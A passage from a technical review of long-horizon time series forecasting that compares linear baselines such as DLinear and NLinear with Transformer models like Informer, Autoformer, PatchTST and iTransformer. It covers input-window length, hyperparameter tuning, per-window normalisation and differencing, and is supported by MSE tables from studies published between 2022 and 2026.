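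The 2023 Traffic result is therefore evidence that calendar information helps when the input window is short, but it is little evidence about attention. In the 2022 comparison, DLinear with 336 hours of input had an MSE of 0.410 on Traffic at 96 steps, against 0.613 for Autoformer. The 6 per cent advantage in the 2023 test is also uncertain because it comes from one score per model and only seven forecasts per road sensor, where the standard protocol would make about 3,500.

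On Traffic, Hugging Face also compared Transformers that forecast each series separately with ones that forecast all series together:

| Model | Each series separately | All series together |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Transformer | 0.876 | 1.046 |
| Informer | 0.924 | 1.131 |
| Autoformer | 0.910 | not tested |
| DLinear | 0.965 | not applicable |

Forecasting all series together raised the error by about a fifth, and both models that did so had higher errors than DLinear. The complaint about per-series forecasting was therefore well founded, but it concerns how Informer could be used. In the form that Zhou and colleagues proposed for multivariate data, Informer was less accurate than a linear model even in a test that its defenders had designed. The ordinary Transformer had the lowest error, so the test does not support Informer's sparse attention or Auto-Correlation.

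Zeng and colleagues had partly addressed this complaint in 2022 with univariate tests, in which every model forecast a single ETT series. DLinear had a lower MSE than Informer in 15 of the 16 dataset-horizon pairs, and a lower MSE than Autoformer in 14. It had a higher MSE in the other three comparisons, all at 720 steps on ETTh1 or ETTh2. But each of these models was trained on one series, whereas the 2023 Transformers were trained on hundreds at once. Training on many similar series may help a Transformer more than a linear layer.

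The complaint about size is harder to judge because the 2023 test used smaller Transformers, applied them to each series separately and shortened the horizon, all in the same experiment. It also rescaled each input window by its own mean and spread, which the original Informer and Autoformer did not do. Any of these changes could have improved accuracy. If the smaller size did, that would suggest the published models were too large for their data, but it would not show that they were as accurate as claimed in 2021.

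### Equal input windows

Zeng and colleagues say in an appendix that they gave each kind of model the window length that suited it, because linear models underfit when the window is short and Transformers tend to overfit when it is long. But they also ran plain Linear with a 96-step window on two datasets, as the last stage of simplifying Informer. The table shows MSE scores, and both Transformers in it use 96-step windows.

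| Dataset | T | Autoformer | FEDformer | Linear, L = 96 | Linear, L = 336 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 96 | 0.449 | 0.376 | 0.400 | 0.375 |
| | 192 | 0.500 | 0.420 | 0.438 | 0.418 |
| | 336 | 0.521 | 0.459 | 0.479 | 0.479 |
| | 720 | 0.514 | 0.506 | 0.515 | 0.624 |
| Exchange-Rate | 96 | 0.197 | 0.148 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| | 192 | 0.300 | 0.271 | 0.155 | 0.167 |
| | 336 | 0.509 | 0.460 | 0.301 | 0.328 |
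| | 720 | 1.447 | 1.195 | 0.763 | 0.964 |

With equal windows, Linear's error is less than half of Informer's in all eight rows. Linear also beats Autoformer in seven rows and ties with it in the eighth, ETTh1 at 720 steps. FEDformer beats Linear at every horizon on ETTh1 but loses to it at every horizon on Exchange-Rate. The unshuffled runs in the shuffling experiment apparently used the same window. Their ranking on ETTh1 is similar, although Linear's lead over Autoformer shrinks to about 1 per cent at the two longest horizons.

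The longer window didn't always help Linear. On ETTh1 it lowered the error by about 5 per cent at the two shorter horizons but raised it by 21 per cent at 720 steps. On Exchange-Rate it raised the error at three of the four horizons, as one would expect if older values carry little information. Zeng and colleagues attribute this increase to the low signal-to-noise ratio of financial data. On these two datasets, their choice of 336 steps made their own model look worse at long horizons.

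The first version of the DLinear paper gave all models the same input window on all nine datasets. DLinear already beat Informer in every case and Autoformer in most, but it beat FEDformer less often. The choice of window therefore cannot explain why DLinear beat Informer, and it explains little of DLinear's advantage over Autoformer. It matters much more for the comparison with FEDformer.

Even with equal windows, the models don't get equal information, because only the Transformers receive the date and time. On Weather, a 96-step window is too short to include the previous day's reading for the same hour, but a Transformer also receives the time of day it is forecasting.

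### The same 96 steps for every model

From 2023, many papers compared all models in a unified setting with a 96-step input window. Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trace this practice to the paper that introduced TimesNet, a model that rearranges a series into two dimensions. For fairness, that paper also gave all models the same input and output layers. The 96-step window was the usual length for Autoformer, but less than a third as long as the window Zeng and colleagues had given their linear models.

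Brigato and colleagues collected DLinear's published MSE on Weather at a horizon of 96 steps and added two runs of their own.

| Setting | Published papers | Brigato and colleagues' runs |
|---|---|---|
| Unified | 0.195–0.196 | 0.198 |
| Tuned | 0.176 | 0.168 |

Tuning lowered the error by 15 per cent in their own runs, and by about 10 per cent in the one earlier paper that reported both settings. The tuned settings include a longer window, so the unified setting made DLinear look considerably weaker than it was. But DLinear still beat Autoformer, whose published MSE is 0.266, and kept more than three quarters of its lead with a window of only 96 steps.

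The effect on comparisons with newer models was larger, because their scores are closer together. *TimeMixer* (2024) introduced a model without attention that uses fully connected layers to process a series at several time scales. According to Brigato and colleagues, the model had the lowest MSE in 93.8 per cent of comparisons in the unified setting, but in 81.2 per cent after each model's settings were tuned.

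A short window can also hurt Transformers. In TSLib, a benchmark of twelve neural models, PatchTST had an average MSE of 0.373 in the unified setting, behind iTransformer (0.342) and N-BEATS (0.371), which doesn't use attention. With the best settings found for each model, PatchTST came first at 0.305, ahead of N-BEATS (0.313) and iTransformer (0.317). The unified setting therefore favoured any model that could do well with little history, rather than simply being biased against linear models.

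Some researchers tuned only the model they were proposing. In *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets*, Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues (2025) cite IRPA, a method whose developers tried lookback windows of 480, 1,920 and 3,600 steps for their own model but left every competitor at 96. By contrast, Abdelmalak and colleagues credit the developers of PatchTST with trying several windows for the competing models.

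### Tuning the window for each model

Abdelmalak and colleagues argue that the window should be tuned like any other setting. They tested DLinear and five newer models, but not Informer or Autoformer. They used seven of the nine datasets, leaving out Exchange-Rate and ILI. For each model, dataset and horizon, they ran 20 trials to choose a window of 96, 192, 336, 512 or 720 steps along with the other settings. They kept the combination with the lowest validation error and averaged its test error over five runs.

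The best window depended on the model. Models that forecast each channel separately, including DLinear, ended up with a 96-step window in only 11 per cent of cases. Models that combine channels ended up with 96 or 192 steps in 55 per cent of cases. On the Weather dataset, with both models in versions that combine channels, the Transformer Crossformer beat TimeMixer at 96 steps but lost to it at 336. The ranking of two models can therefore depend on the window length used to compare them.

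After tuning, PatchTST had the best average rank among ten model variants, 2.14. However, the researchers had run out of memory on Electricity and Traffic, so they copied PatchTST's scores on those datasets from the TimeMixer paper. DLinear's average rank was 5.43, but it came second on ETTh1, with an average MSE of 0.423 against PatchTST's 0.422.

One of DLinear's scores is almost certainly wrong. On Weather, its MSE is 0.374 at 96 steps but 0.210 at 192 and 0.316 at 720. Other researchers report 0.168 to 0.198 at 96 steps. Replacing 0.374 with 0.17 would move DLinear from ninth to fourth on Weather and improve its average rank to 4.71, third overall.

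In a rough comparison with Autoformer's published scores, DLinear, as tuned by Abdelmalak and colleagues, has a lower MSE in 24 of the 28 pairs of dataset and horizon. Autoformer has the lower MSE in the other four. One of these involves the suspect Weather score, and the others are ETTh2 at 336 and 720 steps and ETTm2 at 720 steps, where the difference is small (0.433 against DLinear's 0.458).

DLinear's largest defeat is on ETTh2 at 720 steps, where its MSE was 0.811 against Autoformer's 0.515. The search had chosen a 96-step window for DLinear, the same length as Autoformer's. With a fixed 336-step window and no search, Zeng and colleagues had obtained 0.605. Tuning made the forecast worse, probably because the level of ETTh2 changes over time and settings that do well on the validation months don't suit the test months. Brigato and colleagues' tuned DLinear also did worse on ETTh2, with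 an average MSE of 0.485, compared with 0.431 for the untuned model of 2022 and 0.453 for Autoformer.

Whether DLinear beats Autoformer on ETTh2 therefore depends on how researchers choose DLinear's settings. This sensitivity is a weakness of DLinear more than of linear models in general. NLinear, which carries the last observed level into its forecast, averaged 0.343 on the same data in 2022. Neither tuning study included NLinear.

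Both studies also included data from outside the nine datasets. Abdelmalak and colleagues simulated six chaotic systems, including a double pendulum. The equations of each system link its channels. DLinear ranked last on five of the six. Its average MSE across the six was 0.808, compared with 0.484 for Crossformer. Abdelmalak and colleagues attribute the failure of linear models on these data to the strong links between channels, which DLinear ignores.

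They also tested a version of Crossformer that forecasts each channel separately, and its average MSE was 0.504, so most of the gap between DLinear and Crossformer does not come from combining channels. A more likely reason is that no fixed weighted sum can express how a chaotic system's future depends on its past. TimeMixer, which has no attention, also beat DLinear on all six systems, so the result favours nonlinear models in general over linear ones. The result applies to simulated data without measurement noise, and it is unknown how Informer or Autoformer would have done.

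### Tuning Autoformer

The remaining objection is that nobody had searched for good settings for the older Transformers as carefully as for the newer models. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Hyperparameter Optimization Pipeline for Transformer-Based Time Series Forecasting Models*, ran such a search for Autoformer on three datasets at a horizon of 96 steps. They ran 20 trials per dataset, varying the network size, number of layers and attention heads, batch size, learning rate and number of training epochs, but kept the input window at 96 steps. The table compares their MSE scores with the linear models' scores from the other studies.

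| Dataset | Autoformer, published | Autoformer, tuned | Linear model, L = 96 | DLinear, tuned window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.449 | 0.447 | 0.400 (Linear) | 0.372 |
| Weather | 0.266 | 0.286 | 0.195–0.198 (DLinear) | 0.168 |
| Electricity | 0.201 | 0.198 | – | 0.135 |

The search barely improved Autoformer on ETTh1 and Electricity, and on Weather it produced a test error 7 per cent higher than the published one. An untuned linear model with the same window still has 10 per cent less error on ETTh1 and about 31 per cent less on Weather. On Electricity, DLinear's advantage comes partly from its longer window.

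This is moderate evidence that poor settings did not cause Autoformer's defeat. The search was small compared with the roughly 1.5 million combinations that Xu and colleagues' listed ranges allow, and a tenth of Autoformer's trials ran out of memory. They did not vary dropout, a common way to limit overfitting, although they suggest it as a remedy for the overfitting they saw on Weather. Their result on Weather is worse than the published one, which shows that the search missed better settings.

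Their results also bear on the complaint that the Transformers of 2022 were too large. The search allowed internal vectors as short as 16 numbers, the size that Hugging Face used. On ETTh1, however, the batch size and the number of epochs and attention heads mattered more for Autoformer than the length of the vectors did. This ranking is uncertain because it rests on only 20 trials.

The same study shows how much DLinear's rank among newer models depends on its window. On Weather, the tuned scores were 0.153 for Crossformer, 0.161 for TimeMixer, 0.174 for PatchTST, 0.187 for the Non-stationary Transformer and 0.194 for Mamba, a model without attention. DLinear's unified score of 0.196 would place it behind all five, while its tuned score of 0.168 would place it third. The tuned comparison favors DLinear, because the other models had windows of only 96 steps. With a tuned window, PatchTST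 reached 0.151 in the tests by Abdelmalak and colleagues.

None of these three 2025 studies tuned Informer, and none compared a tuned Autoformer with a tuned linear model. Two larger benchmarks used a more even procedure for the models they covered, according to Brigato and colleagues. BasicTS+ tried four windows from 96 to 720 steps at a horizon of 336 and also tuned the learning rate and batch size. TFB tried up to eight sets of settings for each model. Both concluded that Transformers do better on data with clear, stable patterns. BasicTS+ found DLinear about as good on data without such patterns, and TFB found linear models better on data with strong trends or shifts. Brigato and colleagues dispute the BasicTS+ conclusion because it leaves out PatchTST. They report no separate scores for Informer or Autoformer from either benchmark.

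Zhou and colleagues' original paper still has the most thorough search for good Informer settings, including the window length. Informer's multivariate MSE on ETTh1 at 336 steps was 1.128, more than twice the 0.479 of an untuned linear layer with 96 steps of input. Better settings would have to cut Informer's error by more than half to close that gap.

For Autoformer the gap is smaller, and a longer input window is unlikely to close it, because Wu and colleagues found that Autoformer gained little from one. A small Autoformer that forecasts each channel separately might do better. Hugging Face tested such a model on the Traffic dataset, but only for forecasts 24 hours ahead and against a linear model with two days of input.

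## 2022 to 2026: normalisation, patches and what made later Transformers competitive

Tuning did little for Autoformer, but the published searches varied only its settings and left its design fixed. Between 2022 and 2026, researchers changed how Transformers prepare each input window and what their attention compares, and the new models began to beat DLinear. These experiments help show how much of the 2021 models' deficit came from attention and how much came from the rest of the design.

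### Removing the level and scale of each window

The 2021 experiments standardised each channel once, using the mean and spread of the training data. If the level of a series later moves, the test windows contain values that the network rarely met in training. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Reversible Instance Normalization for Accurate Time-Series Forecasting Against Distribution Shift*, proposed standardising each window by its own mean and spread, and restoring both in the forecast. For a window x of L values, their method, RevIN, computes

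μₓ = (1/L) Σ xᵢ

σₓ² = (1/(L − 1)) Σ (xᵢ − μₓ)²

x̃ = α (x − μₓ)/σₓ + β

ŷ = σₓ (f(x̃) − β)/α + μₓ.

Here f is any forecasting model, and α and β are learned numbers that stay the same for all windows.

The window 10, 12, 11, 13 has a mean of 11.5 and a spread of 1.29, so with α = 1 and β = 0 the model receives −1.16, 0.39, −0.39 and 1.16. If it outputs 0.5, the forecast is 11.5 + 0.5 × 1.29 = 12.15. The window 110, 112, 111, 113 produces the same four inputs and a forecast of 112.15, so the model doesn't have to learn separately how to forecast at the higher level.

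RevIN therefore supplies the direct path from input to output that Informer lacked. If the network outputs zero, the forecast is the mean of the window. NLinear does something similar with the last value, and the choice between the two matters when a series has no stable mean. On a random walk whose steps have variance σ², forecasting the mean of a 96-step window instead of the last value adds 31.5σ² to the expected squared error at every step. Repeat's error averages 48.5σ² over a 96-step horizon, so the window mean's error is 65 per cent higher.

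NLinear had the advantage of normalisation over Informer in 2022. The plain Linear model did not, but it still beat Informer in all 36 combinations of dataset and horizon. A linear layer can learn to carry the level of the series forward, because any row of weights that sums to 1 does so. The missing normalisation is therefore more a weakness of Informer's design than an unfairness in the comparison.

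*On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization* (Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues, 2026) tested the parts of RevIN separately on PatchTST, using customers and sensors that the model had not seen in training. The table gives the MSE for an input window and a horizon that are both 504 steps long. Solar contains the output of photovoltaic plants and is not one of the nine standard datasets. The errors in the table are on a different scale from the benchmark scores.

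| Dataset | One mean and spread for all data | RevIN without α and β | Full RevIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 23.04 | 1.23 | 1.22 |
| Solar | 3.59 | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| Traffic | 6.99 | 8.29 | 8.28 |

The learned α and β made no practical difference. Normalising each window cut the error on Electricity by 95 per cent, but the gain would be smaller on the standard benchmark. The data here were scaled with a single mean and spread for all customers, which preserves the large differences in how much electricity they use. The usual protocol already removes those differences by standardising each channel separately.

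RevIN raised the error on Traffic by 19 per cent. Berthelier and colleagues found that the sensors and periods in this dataset differ little, so there was little shift to correct. Normalising also discards a window's level, which can help to predict what comes next. If a road is unusually busy, for example, traffic will probably fall back towards its normal level, but after normalisation the model can no longer tell that the road was busy.

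### The Non-stationary Transformer

Yong Liu and colleagues published a related method, the Non-stationary Transformer, in May 2022, the same month Zeng and colleagues released their comparison. It also normalises each window and restores the level and scale afterwards, but without α and β. It is designed to return the information that normalisation removes to the attention layers.

The loss is easy to see with two windows, 10, 12, 11, 13 and 100, 120, 110, 130. Both become the same four numbers after normalisation, so a Transformer computes the same attention weights for both. On the raw data the weights would differ. Write Q and K for the queries and keys from the raw window and Q′ and K′ for those from the normalised one. If the maps that produce them are linear and the whole window has one spread σₓ, then

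softmax(QKᵀ/√d) = softmax((σₓ² Q′K′ᵀ + 1μ_QᵀKᵀ)/√d),

where μ_Q is the average query and 1 is a column of ones. Multiplying out QKᵀ also produces terms that are constant along each row, but softmax ignores these. The raw attention weights can therefore be recovered from the normalised window with one scaling factor and one shift for each key. Real networks are not linear, so the Non-stationary Transformer learns approximations, τ and Δ, from the raw window and its statistics:

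softmax((τQ′K′ᵀ + 1Δᵀ)/√d)V′.

Suppose the scaled dot products of a query with three keys are 1, 0 and 0, and Δ is zero. With τ = 1, the first key gets 58 per cent of the weight. In a window with twice the spread, τ should be about 4, which raises the first key's weight to 96 per cent.

Liu and colleagues added both parts to existing models and tested them on the six datasets from the Autoformer paper. MSE fell by an average of 47 per cent for Informer, 49 per cent for the ordinary Transformer and about 11 per cent for Autoformer.

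These averages roughly show how much of Informer's deficit came from lacking normalisation and the two correction terms. On the same six datasets, NLinear's published MSE is on average about 60 per cent lower than Informer's. Adding normalisation and the correction terms to Informer, while keeping its attention, closed most of that gap, although NLinear also had a longer input window.

The gain is also about as large as that from replacing Informer with Autoformer, whose MSE was about 42 per cent lower. Wu and colleagues' tests had not shown whether Autoformer improved on Informer because it repeatedly splits off the trend or simply because its decoder starts from the recent mean. The Non-stationary Transformer has no trend split, so its result favours the second explanation. Autoformer's small gain from normalisation also favours it, since Autoformer already had a way to carry the series'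 level into its forecast.

For Autoformer, then, normalisation leaves most of the deficit in place, since NLinear's MSE was 29 per cent lower on average.

Normalisation did not solve the problem of exchange rates either. An ordinary Transformer with Liu and colleagues' additions had an MSE of 0.111 on Exchange-Rate at 96 steps, much better than Autoformer's 0.197 but still 37 per cent above Repeat's 0.081. This might be expected, since the method restores the window's mean rather than its last value.

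### PatchTST: segments instead of single steps

Informer and Autoformer turn each time step into a vector, or token, that combines the readings of all channels. Yuqi Nie and colleagues changed both features of this design in PatchTST, which they released in late 2022. It works as follows:

1. The model handles each channel separately, with the same weights for all of them, and normalises the window.
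2. It cuts the window into overlapping patches of 16 steps, with a new patch starting every 8 steps. A window of 336 steps, padded at the end, gives 42 patches.
3. A linear map turns each patch into a vector, and the model adds a positional encoding.
4. Ordinary full attention combines the patches of one channel.
5. A final linear layer converts all the resulting vectors into the T forecasts at once.

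A single reading means little by itself, as Zeng and colleagues had argued in their case against attention, but a patch of 16 readings contains a rise, a fall or a peak that attention can compare with others. Patches also reduce the computation needed for long windows. Full attention over 336 single steps needs 112,896 dot products, while attention over 42 patches needs 1,764, a greater saving than Informer's sparse attention achieves at that length.

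Handling the channels separately gives the model more examples to learn from. Traffic has 862 sensors, so one stretch of its data provides 862 examples to a model that forecasts each sensor with the same weights, but only one to a model that combines all channels. DLinear had this advantage over Informer and Autoformer in 2022, and PatchTST removed it by also handling channels separately.

PatchTST beats DLinear when both have long windows. Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2026), in *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, tuned both models and gave them calendar information and the same number of past steps: 336 on Electricity, Weather and Traffic, and 96 on Solar. PatchTST had the lower MSE in all 16 combinations of dataset and horizon. For forecasts 96 steps ahead, its MSE was 11 to 20 per cent lower. At 720 steps ahead, the margin was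 3 per cent on Electricity and Weather and 6 per cent on Traffic, but still 16 per cent on Solar.

Attention-based forecasters can therefore beat this simple baseline, at least on these four datasets. PatchTST's success counts against the broad claim that attention cannot work for long horizons, but it does not vindicate Informer and Autoformer, whose scores are unchanged. PatchTST has no sparse attention, Auto-Correlation, distilling or decoder with placeholders. It shares with Informer only the general idea of attention, which the 2021 papers took from the ordinary Transformer.

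### iTransformer: attention across channels

iTransformer, published by Yong Liu and colleagues in 2023, treats the whole window of one channel as a token. A small network processes each channel's past, and attention then compares the channels. On the Electricity dataset, the attention layer compares 321 customers, whereas Informer's compares 96 hours.

With 96 past steps for both models and a horizon of 96, iTransformer clearly beats DLinear. Moretti and colleagues ran this comparison with and without calendar information:

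| Dataset | iTransformer, with calendar | DLinear, with calendar | iTransformer, without | DLinear, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.154 | 0.193 | 0.167 | 0.195 |
| Weather | 0.170 | 0.199 | 0.176 | 0.196 |
| Traffic | 0.409 | 0.609 | 0.444 | 0.648 |
| Solar | 0.197 | 0.246 | 0.221 | 0.285 |

Published comparisons usually give calendar information to iTransformer but not to DLinear. On the Traffic dataset, iTransformer's error is 37 per cent lower than DLinear's under this arrangement. It is still 33 and 31 per cent lower in the two comparisons where both models get the same inputs, so the calendar information explains little of iTransformer's lead.

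The short window explains more. In their tuned experiments, Moretti and colleagues obtained errors of 0.148 on Electricity, 0.171 on Weather and 0.393 on Traffic for iTransformer with 96 past steps. DLinear with 336 steps scored 0.140, 0.173 and 0.407, so it was ahead on Electricity and close behind on the other two.

On Traffic, with a window of 96 steps for both models and a horizon of 96, Autoformer's published MSE of 0.613 is lower than DLinear's 0.648. In the calendar test, DLinear also receives the calendar values for the last step of its window, and its error falls to 0.609, about level with Autoformer's.

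In the iTransformer paper, Liu and colleagues kept Informer's sparse attention but used the iTransformer layout, which applies attention across channels. The table gives the MSE averaged over the four horizons, with a 96-step window for every model.

| Dataset | Informer | Informer's attention across channels | Full attention across channels | DLinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.311 | 0.216 | 0.178 | 0.212 |
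| Traffic | 0.764 | 0.662 | 0.428 | 0.625 |
| Weather | 0.634 | 0.271 | 0.258 | 0.265 |

The new layout lowered Informer's error by 31, 13 and 57 per cent on the three datasets. Some of that reduction may come from normalisation, which the published iTransformer code also applies to each window. Much of Informer's deficit evidently came from what its attention was applied to. With the new layout, Informer's attention still gave slightly higher error than DLinear on all three datasets, even though the window length put DLinear at a disadvantage.

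Sparse attention itself also increased the error, by 5 per cent relative to full attention on Weather, 21 per cent on Electricity and 55 per cent on Traffic. With Informer's usual setting, the layer computes full attention for about 15 of the 21 channels in Weather, 29 of the 321 in Electricity and 34 of the 862 in Traffic, and gives all the others the same average. The increase in error was larger where a smaller share of channels received full attention. This is consistent with the averaging causing the extra error, though three datasets can't establish that.

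iTransformer did not need full attention across channels, the feature for which it is known, to be accurate. Moretti and colleagues replaced the attention layer with a small feed-forward network, so that no channel could influence another. The MSE at 96 steps rose from 0.148 to 0.149 on Electricity, stayed at 0.171 on Weather, and fell from 0.393 to 0.390 on Traffic and from 0.208 to 0.194 on Solar. If attention across channels is unnecessary, Informer's version of it probably did harm by adding a crude average to most channels, rather than by missing useful links between them.

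### Changing one design choice at a time

These tests belong to a wider argument. Moretti and colleagues object that published comparisons set whole models against each other although the models differ in several respects at once, so nobody can tell which difference produced the result. They separate four:

- whether all series share the same parameters;
- what preparation and extra inputs the model receives;
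- how it processes the past of one series;
- how it combines different series.

They varied each in turn on Electricity, Weather, Traffic and Solar. For the second, they tested only calendar information, not normalisation.

The first difference is easy to overlook because it often appears only in the code. If all parameters are shared, two customers with the same last 96 readings get the same forecast, even if one is a bakery and the other an office. Some models avoid this by learning a few parameters for each series, used as an extra input or in the normalisation step. The table shows the MSE at 96 steps with and without these parameters. Moretti and colleagues built the plain Transformer in the third column for this comparison.

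| Dataset | Parameters | Transformer | Crossformer | TimeMixer | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | All shared | 0.151 | 0.146 | 0.180 | 0.154 |
| | Some series-specific | 0.136 | 0.141 | 0.151 | 0.139 |
| Weather | All shared | 0.177 | 0.164 | 0.178 | 0.170 |
| | Some series-specific | 0.153 | 0.154 | 0.164 | 0.154 |
| Traffic | All shared | 0.392 | 0.512 | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| | Some series-specific | 0.417 | 0.540 | 0.464 | 0.435 |
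| Solar | All shared | 0.205 | 0.166 | 0.367 | 0.197 |
| | Some series-specific | 0.196 | 0.177 | 0.366 | 0.189 |

On Electricity, Crossformer is the best of the four models when all parameters are shared and third when they are not. Without full sharing, TimeMixer's error on this dataset falls by 16 per cent, a bigger change than many papers report for a new architecture. All four models also improve on Weather, where the channels are different physical quantities such as pressure and rainfall. On Traffic, where the channels are similar sensors, three of the four get worse by 5 to 6 per cent.

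Each comparison used the same untuned settings on both sides. TimeMixer reached 0.199 on Solar after tuning, so the 0.367 in this table understates how accurate it can be.

The third test is the most relevant to attention. Moretti and colleagues built a simple framework with RevIN, calendar information and series-specific parameters, and changed only the part that processes past data. They tried, among others, a multilayer perceptron (MLP, a plain network of fully connected layers), a recurrent network, a convolutional network, full attention, and a pyramid-shaped attention like that of Pyraformer, which lost to the linear layers in 2022. All but the MLP first grouped the time steps into something like patches. The table gives the MSE at the shortest and longest horizons.

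| Model | Electricity, 96 | 720 | Weather, 96 | 720 | Traffic, 96 | 720 | Solar, 96 | 720 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 0.140 | 0.203 | 0.173 | 0.331 | 0.407 | 0.461 | 0.246 | 0.294 |
| Linear, separate weights per channel | 0.134 | 0.201 | 0.144 | 0.316 | 0.426 | 0.482 | 0.223 | 0.272 |
| MLP | 0.129 | 0.205 | 0.148 | 0.324 | 0.376 | 0.456 | 0.194 | 0.254 |
| Recurrent | 0.127 | 0.225 | 0.148 | 0.324 | 0.362 | 0.497 | 0.192 | 0.249 |
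| Convolutional | 0.130 | 0.202 | 0.148 | 0.329 | 0.364 | 0.434 | 0.193 | 0.246 |
| Full attention | 0.129 | 0.202 | 0.149 | 0.330 | 0.362 | 0.434 | 0.203 | 0.248 |
| Pyramidal attention | 0.129 | 0.200 | 0.148 | 0.328 | 0.365 | 0.434 | 0.189 | 0.248 |
| PatchTST | 0.125 | 0.197 | 0.148 | 0.322 | 0.345 | 0.435 | 0.197 | 0.247 |

The pyramidal attention beats DLinear at all four horizons on all four datasets. Attention of this kind had failed in 2022, but it was competitive once the model used normalised windows, grouped time steps and mostly shared weights. This is perhaps the best evidence that the early Transformers lost largely for reasons other than attention. The evidence is indirect for Informer and Autoformer, which Moretti and colleagues did not test.

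The table also shows that attention adds little. At 96 steps, the MLP achieves about three quarters of PatchTST's improvement over DLinear on Electricity, half of it on Traffic and all of it on Weather and Solar. The convolutional network is within 6 per cent of PatchTST at every horizon on every dataset. This fits Liang and colleagues' experiment, in which PatchTST did about as well with equal attention weights.

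In slides for ICML, Moretti and colleagues write that properly configured MLPs and recurrent networks "match or beat complex architectures". That is fair for Weather and Solar, but on Electricity and Traffic, PatchTST's error is 3 to 8 per cent below the MLP's at every horizon.

For the recurrent network, the claim holds mainly at 96 steps. At 192 steps, its MSE on Electricity rises to 0.167, against 0.154 for DLinear, and it is also higher than DLinear's at the two longer horizons. All models kept the settings chosen for 96 steps, which may have hurt the recurrent network most. Its score at 96 steps is also uncertain, because its MSE on Electricity is 0.147 in the main text but 0.127 in the appendix.

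A linear model fitted directly by least squares, with separate weights for each channel, has the lowest MSE of any model in the study, including the networks, on Weather at all four horizons. Its MAE is higher than PatchTST's, so it makes fewer large errors but is less accurate on typical steps. On Traffic, separate weights make the linear model worse. Brigato and colleagues likewise found no consistent winner among recent models.

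Peiwang Tang and Weitai Zhang, who introduced PatchMLP at AAAI in 2025, attribute the success of the later Transformers largely to patches. Their model keeps the patches but replaces attention with fully connected layers, and it outperformed Transformers in their tests. It also mixes information between channels, which they consider important, whereas Moretti and colleagues found that iTransformer performed no worse without such mixing. These results need not conflict, because they concern different models, but they are a reason not to generalise about channel mixing.

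TimeRecipe, presented at ICLR in 2026, covers more combinations. Zhiyuan Zhao and colleagues treated normalisation, trend splitting, token form and network type as interchangeable modules, and ran more than 10,000 experiments. Some combinations beat the best published models, and the best choice of modules depended on the data and the horizon. Any one component, including attention, is therefore unlikely to explain why some forecasting models do well everywhere.

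### Differencing the data for Informer

The most direct test of how data preparation affects Informer comes from outside the long-horizon literature. *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?* (Padilha, de Mattos Neto and Cruz, 2026) tested 11 models, including Informer, on about 29,000 series from M4, a forecasting competition with data from economics, industry and other fields. It ran each model with all 16 on/off combinations of four reversible preparation steps: a power transformation that evens out the variance, ordinary differencing, seasonal differencing and standardisation.

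Differencing replaces each value with its change from the previous one. The model forecasts these changes, and adding their running total to the last observed value gives the forecast. The table shows the MASE for the four combinations of differencing and standardisation.

| Preparation | Informer | Linear regression | MLP | PatchTST | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 106.75 | 2.87 | 31.88 | 2.77 | 2.35 |
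| Standardised | 5.51 | 2.87 | 4.86 | 2.66 | 2.30 |
| Differenced | 3.12 | 2.27 | 3.10 | 3.16 | 2.23 |
| Differenced and standardised | 2.25 | 2.27 | 2.21 | 3.04 | 2.20 |

The extreme score of 106.75 has little bearing on the dispute, because nobody in the long-horizon literature gives Informer raw data. In the second row, which is closest to the usual practice, Informer's error is nearly twice that of linear regression. When differencing is added, Informer's error falls by 59 per cent and the two models are level. Informer then also beats PatchTST's best score across the 16 preparations, which is 2.48.

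Like RevIN and NLinear's subtraction, differencing helps because the network no longer has to reproduce the level of the series. If Informer outputs zero for every change, the forecast is the same as Repeat's. PatchTST already normalises its windows, and differencing made its forecasts worse.

Padilha and colleagues also trained the models separately on each series. Informer's best score was then 2.35, with differencing alone, and linear regression's was 2.28. Informer did not clearly beat linear regression in either test, so its more complex design brought no visible benefit to justify the longer training.

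Informer does beat linear regression in another of their comparisons, which picks the best of the 16 preparations for each series after the fact. Its MASE is then 1.14, against 1.48 for linear regression and 1.38 for ARIMA, and close to the lowest score of 1.13, shared by the MLP and N-BEATS. But no forecaster could make these choices in advance, and the procedure favours models whose results vary widely, because they have a better chance of one lucky forecast in 16 attempts. Padilha and colleagues also warn against reading their rankings as a fully optimised leaderboard, since they kept each model's settings fixed.

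The main limitation is that the forecast horizons were short, at 8 steps for quarterly data, 13 for weekly, 14 for daily and 48 for hourly. For the quarterly series, which make up 83 per cent of the total, the models received only four past values. With windows that short, Informer's usual rule for choosing queries selects all of them, so its sparse attention becomes ordinary attention.

Differencing may stop helping at long horizons, because a constant bias in the predicted changes accumulates with each step, as it can in iterated forecasting. RevIN and NLinear avoid this problem because they restore the level without summing predicted changes.

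## 2024 to 2026: how strong a linear baseline can be

While some researchers improved the Transformers, others studied the linear models that had beaten them. Zeng and colleagues had done little to tune their linear layers, so a better-fitted linear model might be an even stronger baseline.

### DLinear and NLinear as ordinary regression

Toner and Darlow (2024), in *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models*, show that the linear models of 2022 are all ordinary linear regression, with or without a constraint. If D is the matrix that computes DLinear's moving average of a window x, and B and C are its seasonal and trend layers, the forecast is

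B(x − Dx) + C(Dx) + b = (B − BD + CD)x + b.

The right-hand side is a single weight matrix times the window plus a constant, which is the Linear model. Setting B = C = A makes that weight matrix equal to A, for any A, so Linear and DLinear can produce exactly the same forecasts.

NLinear is more restricted because it subtracts the last value first. Suppose the window has three values and the model predicts two. The layer's weights on the first two values are 0.2 and 0.3 for the first prediction, and 0.5 and −0.1 for the second. The weight on the third value has no effect, because that value is always zero after the subtraction. The window 10, 14, 12 becomes −2, 2, 0, and the predictions are 12 + 0.2 = 12.2 and 12 − 1.2 = 10.8. A plain linear layer makes the same predictions from the original window with these weights:

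| Prediction | Weight on 10 | Weight on 14 | Weight on 12 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10.8 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 1 |

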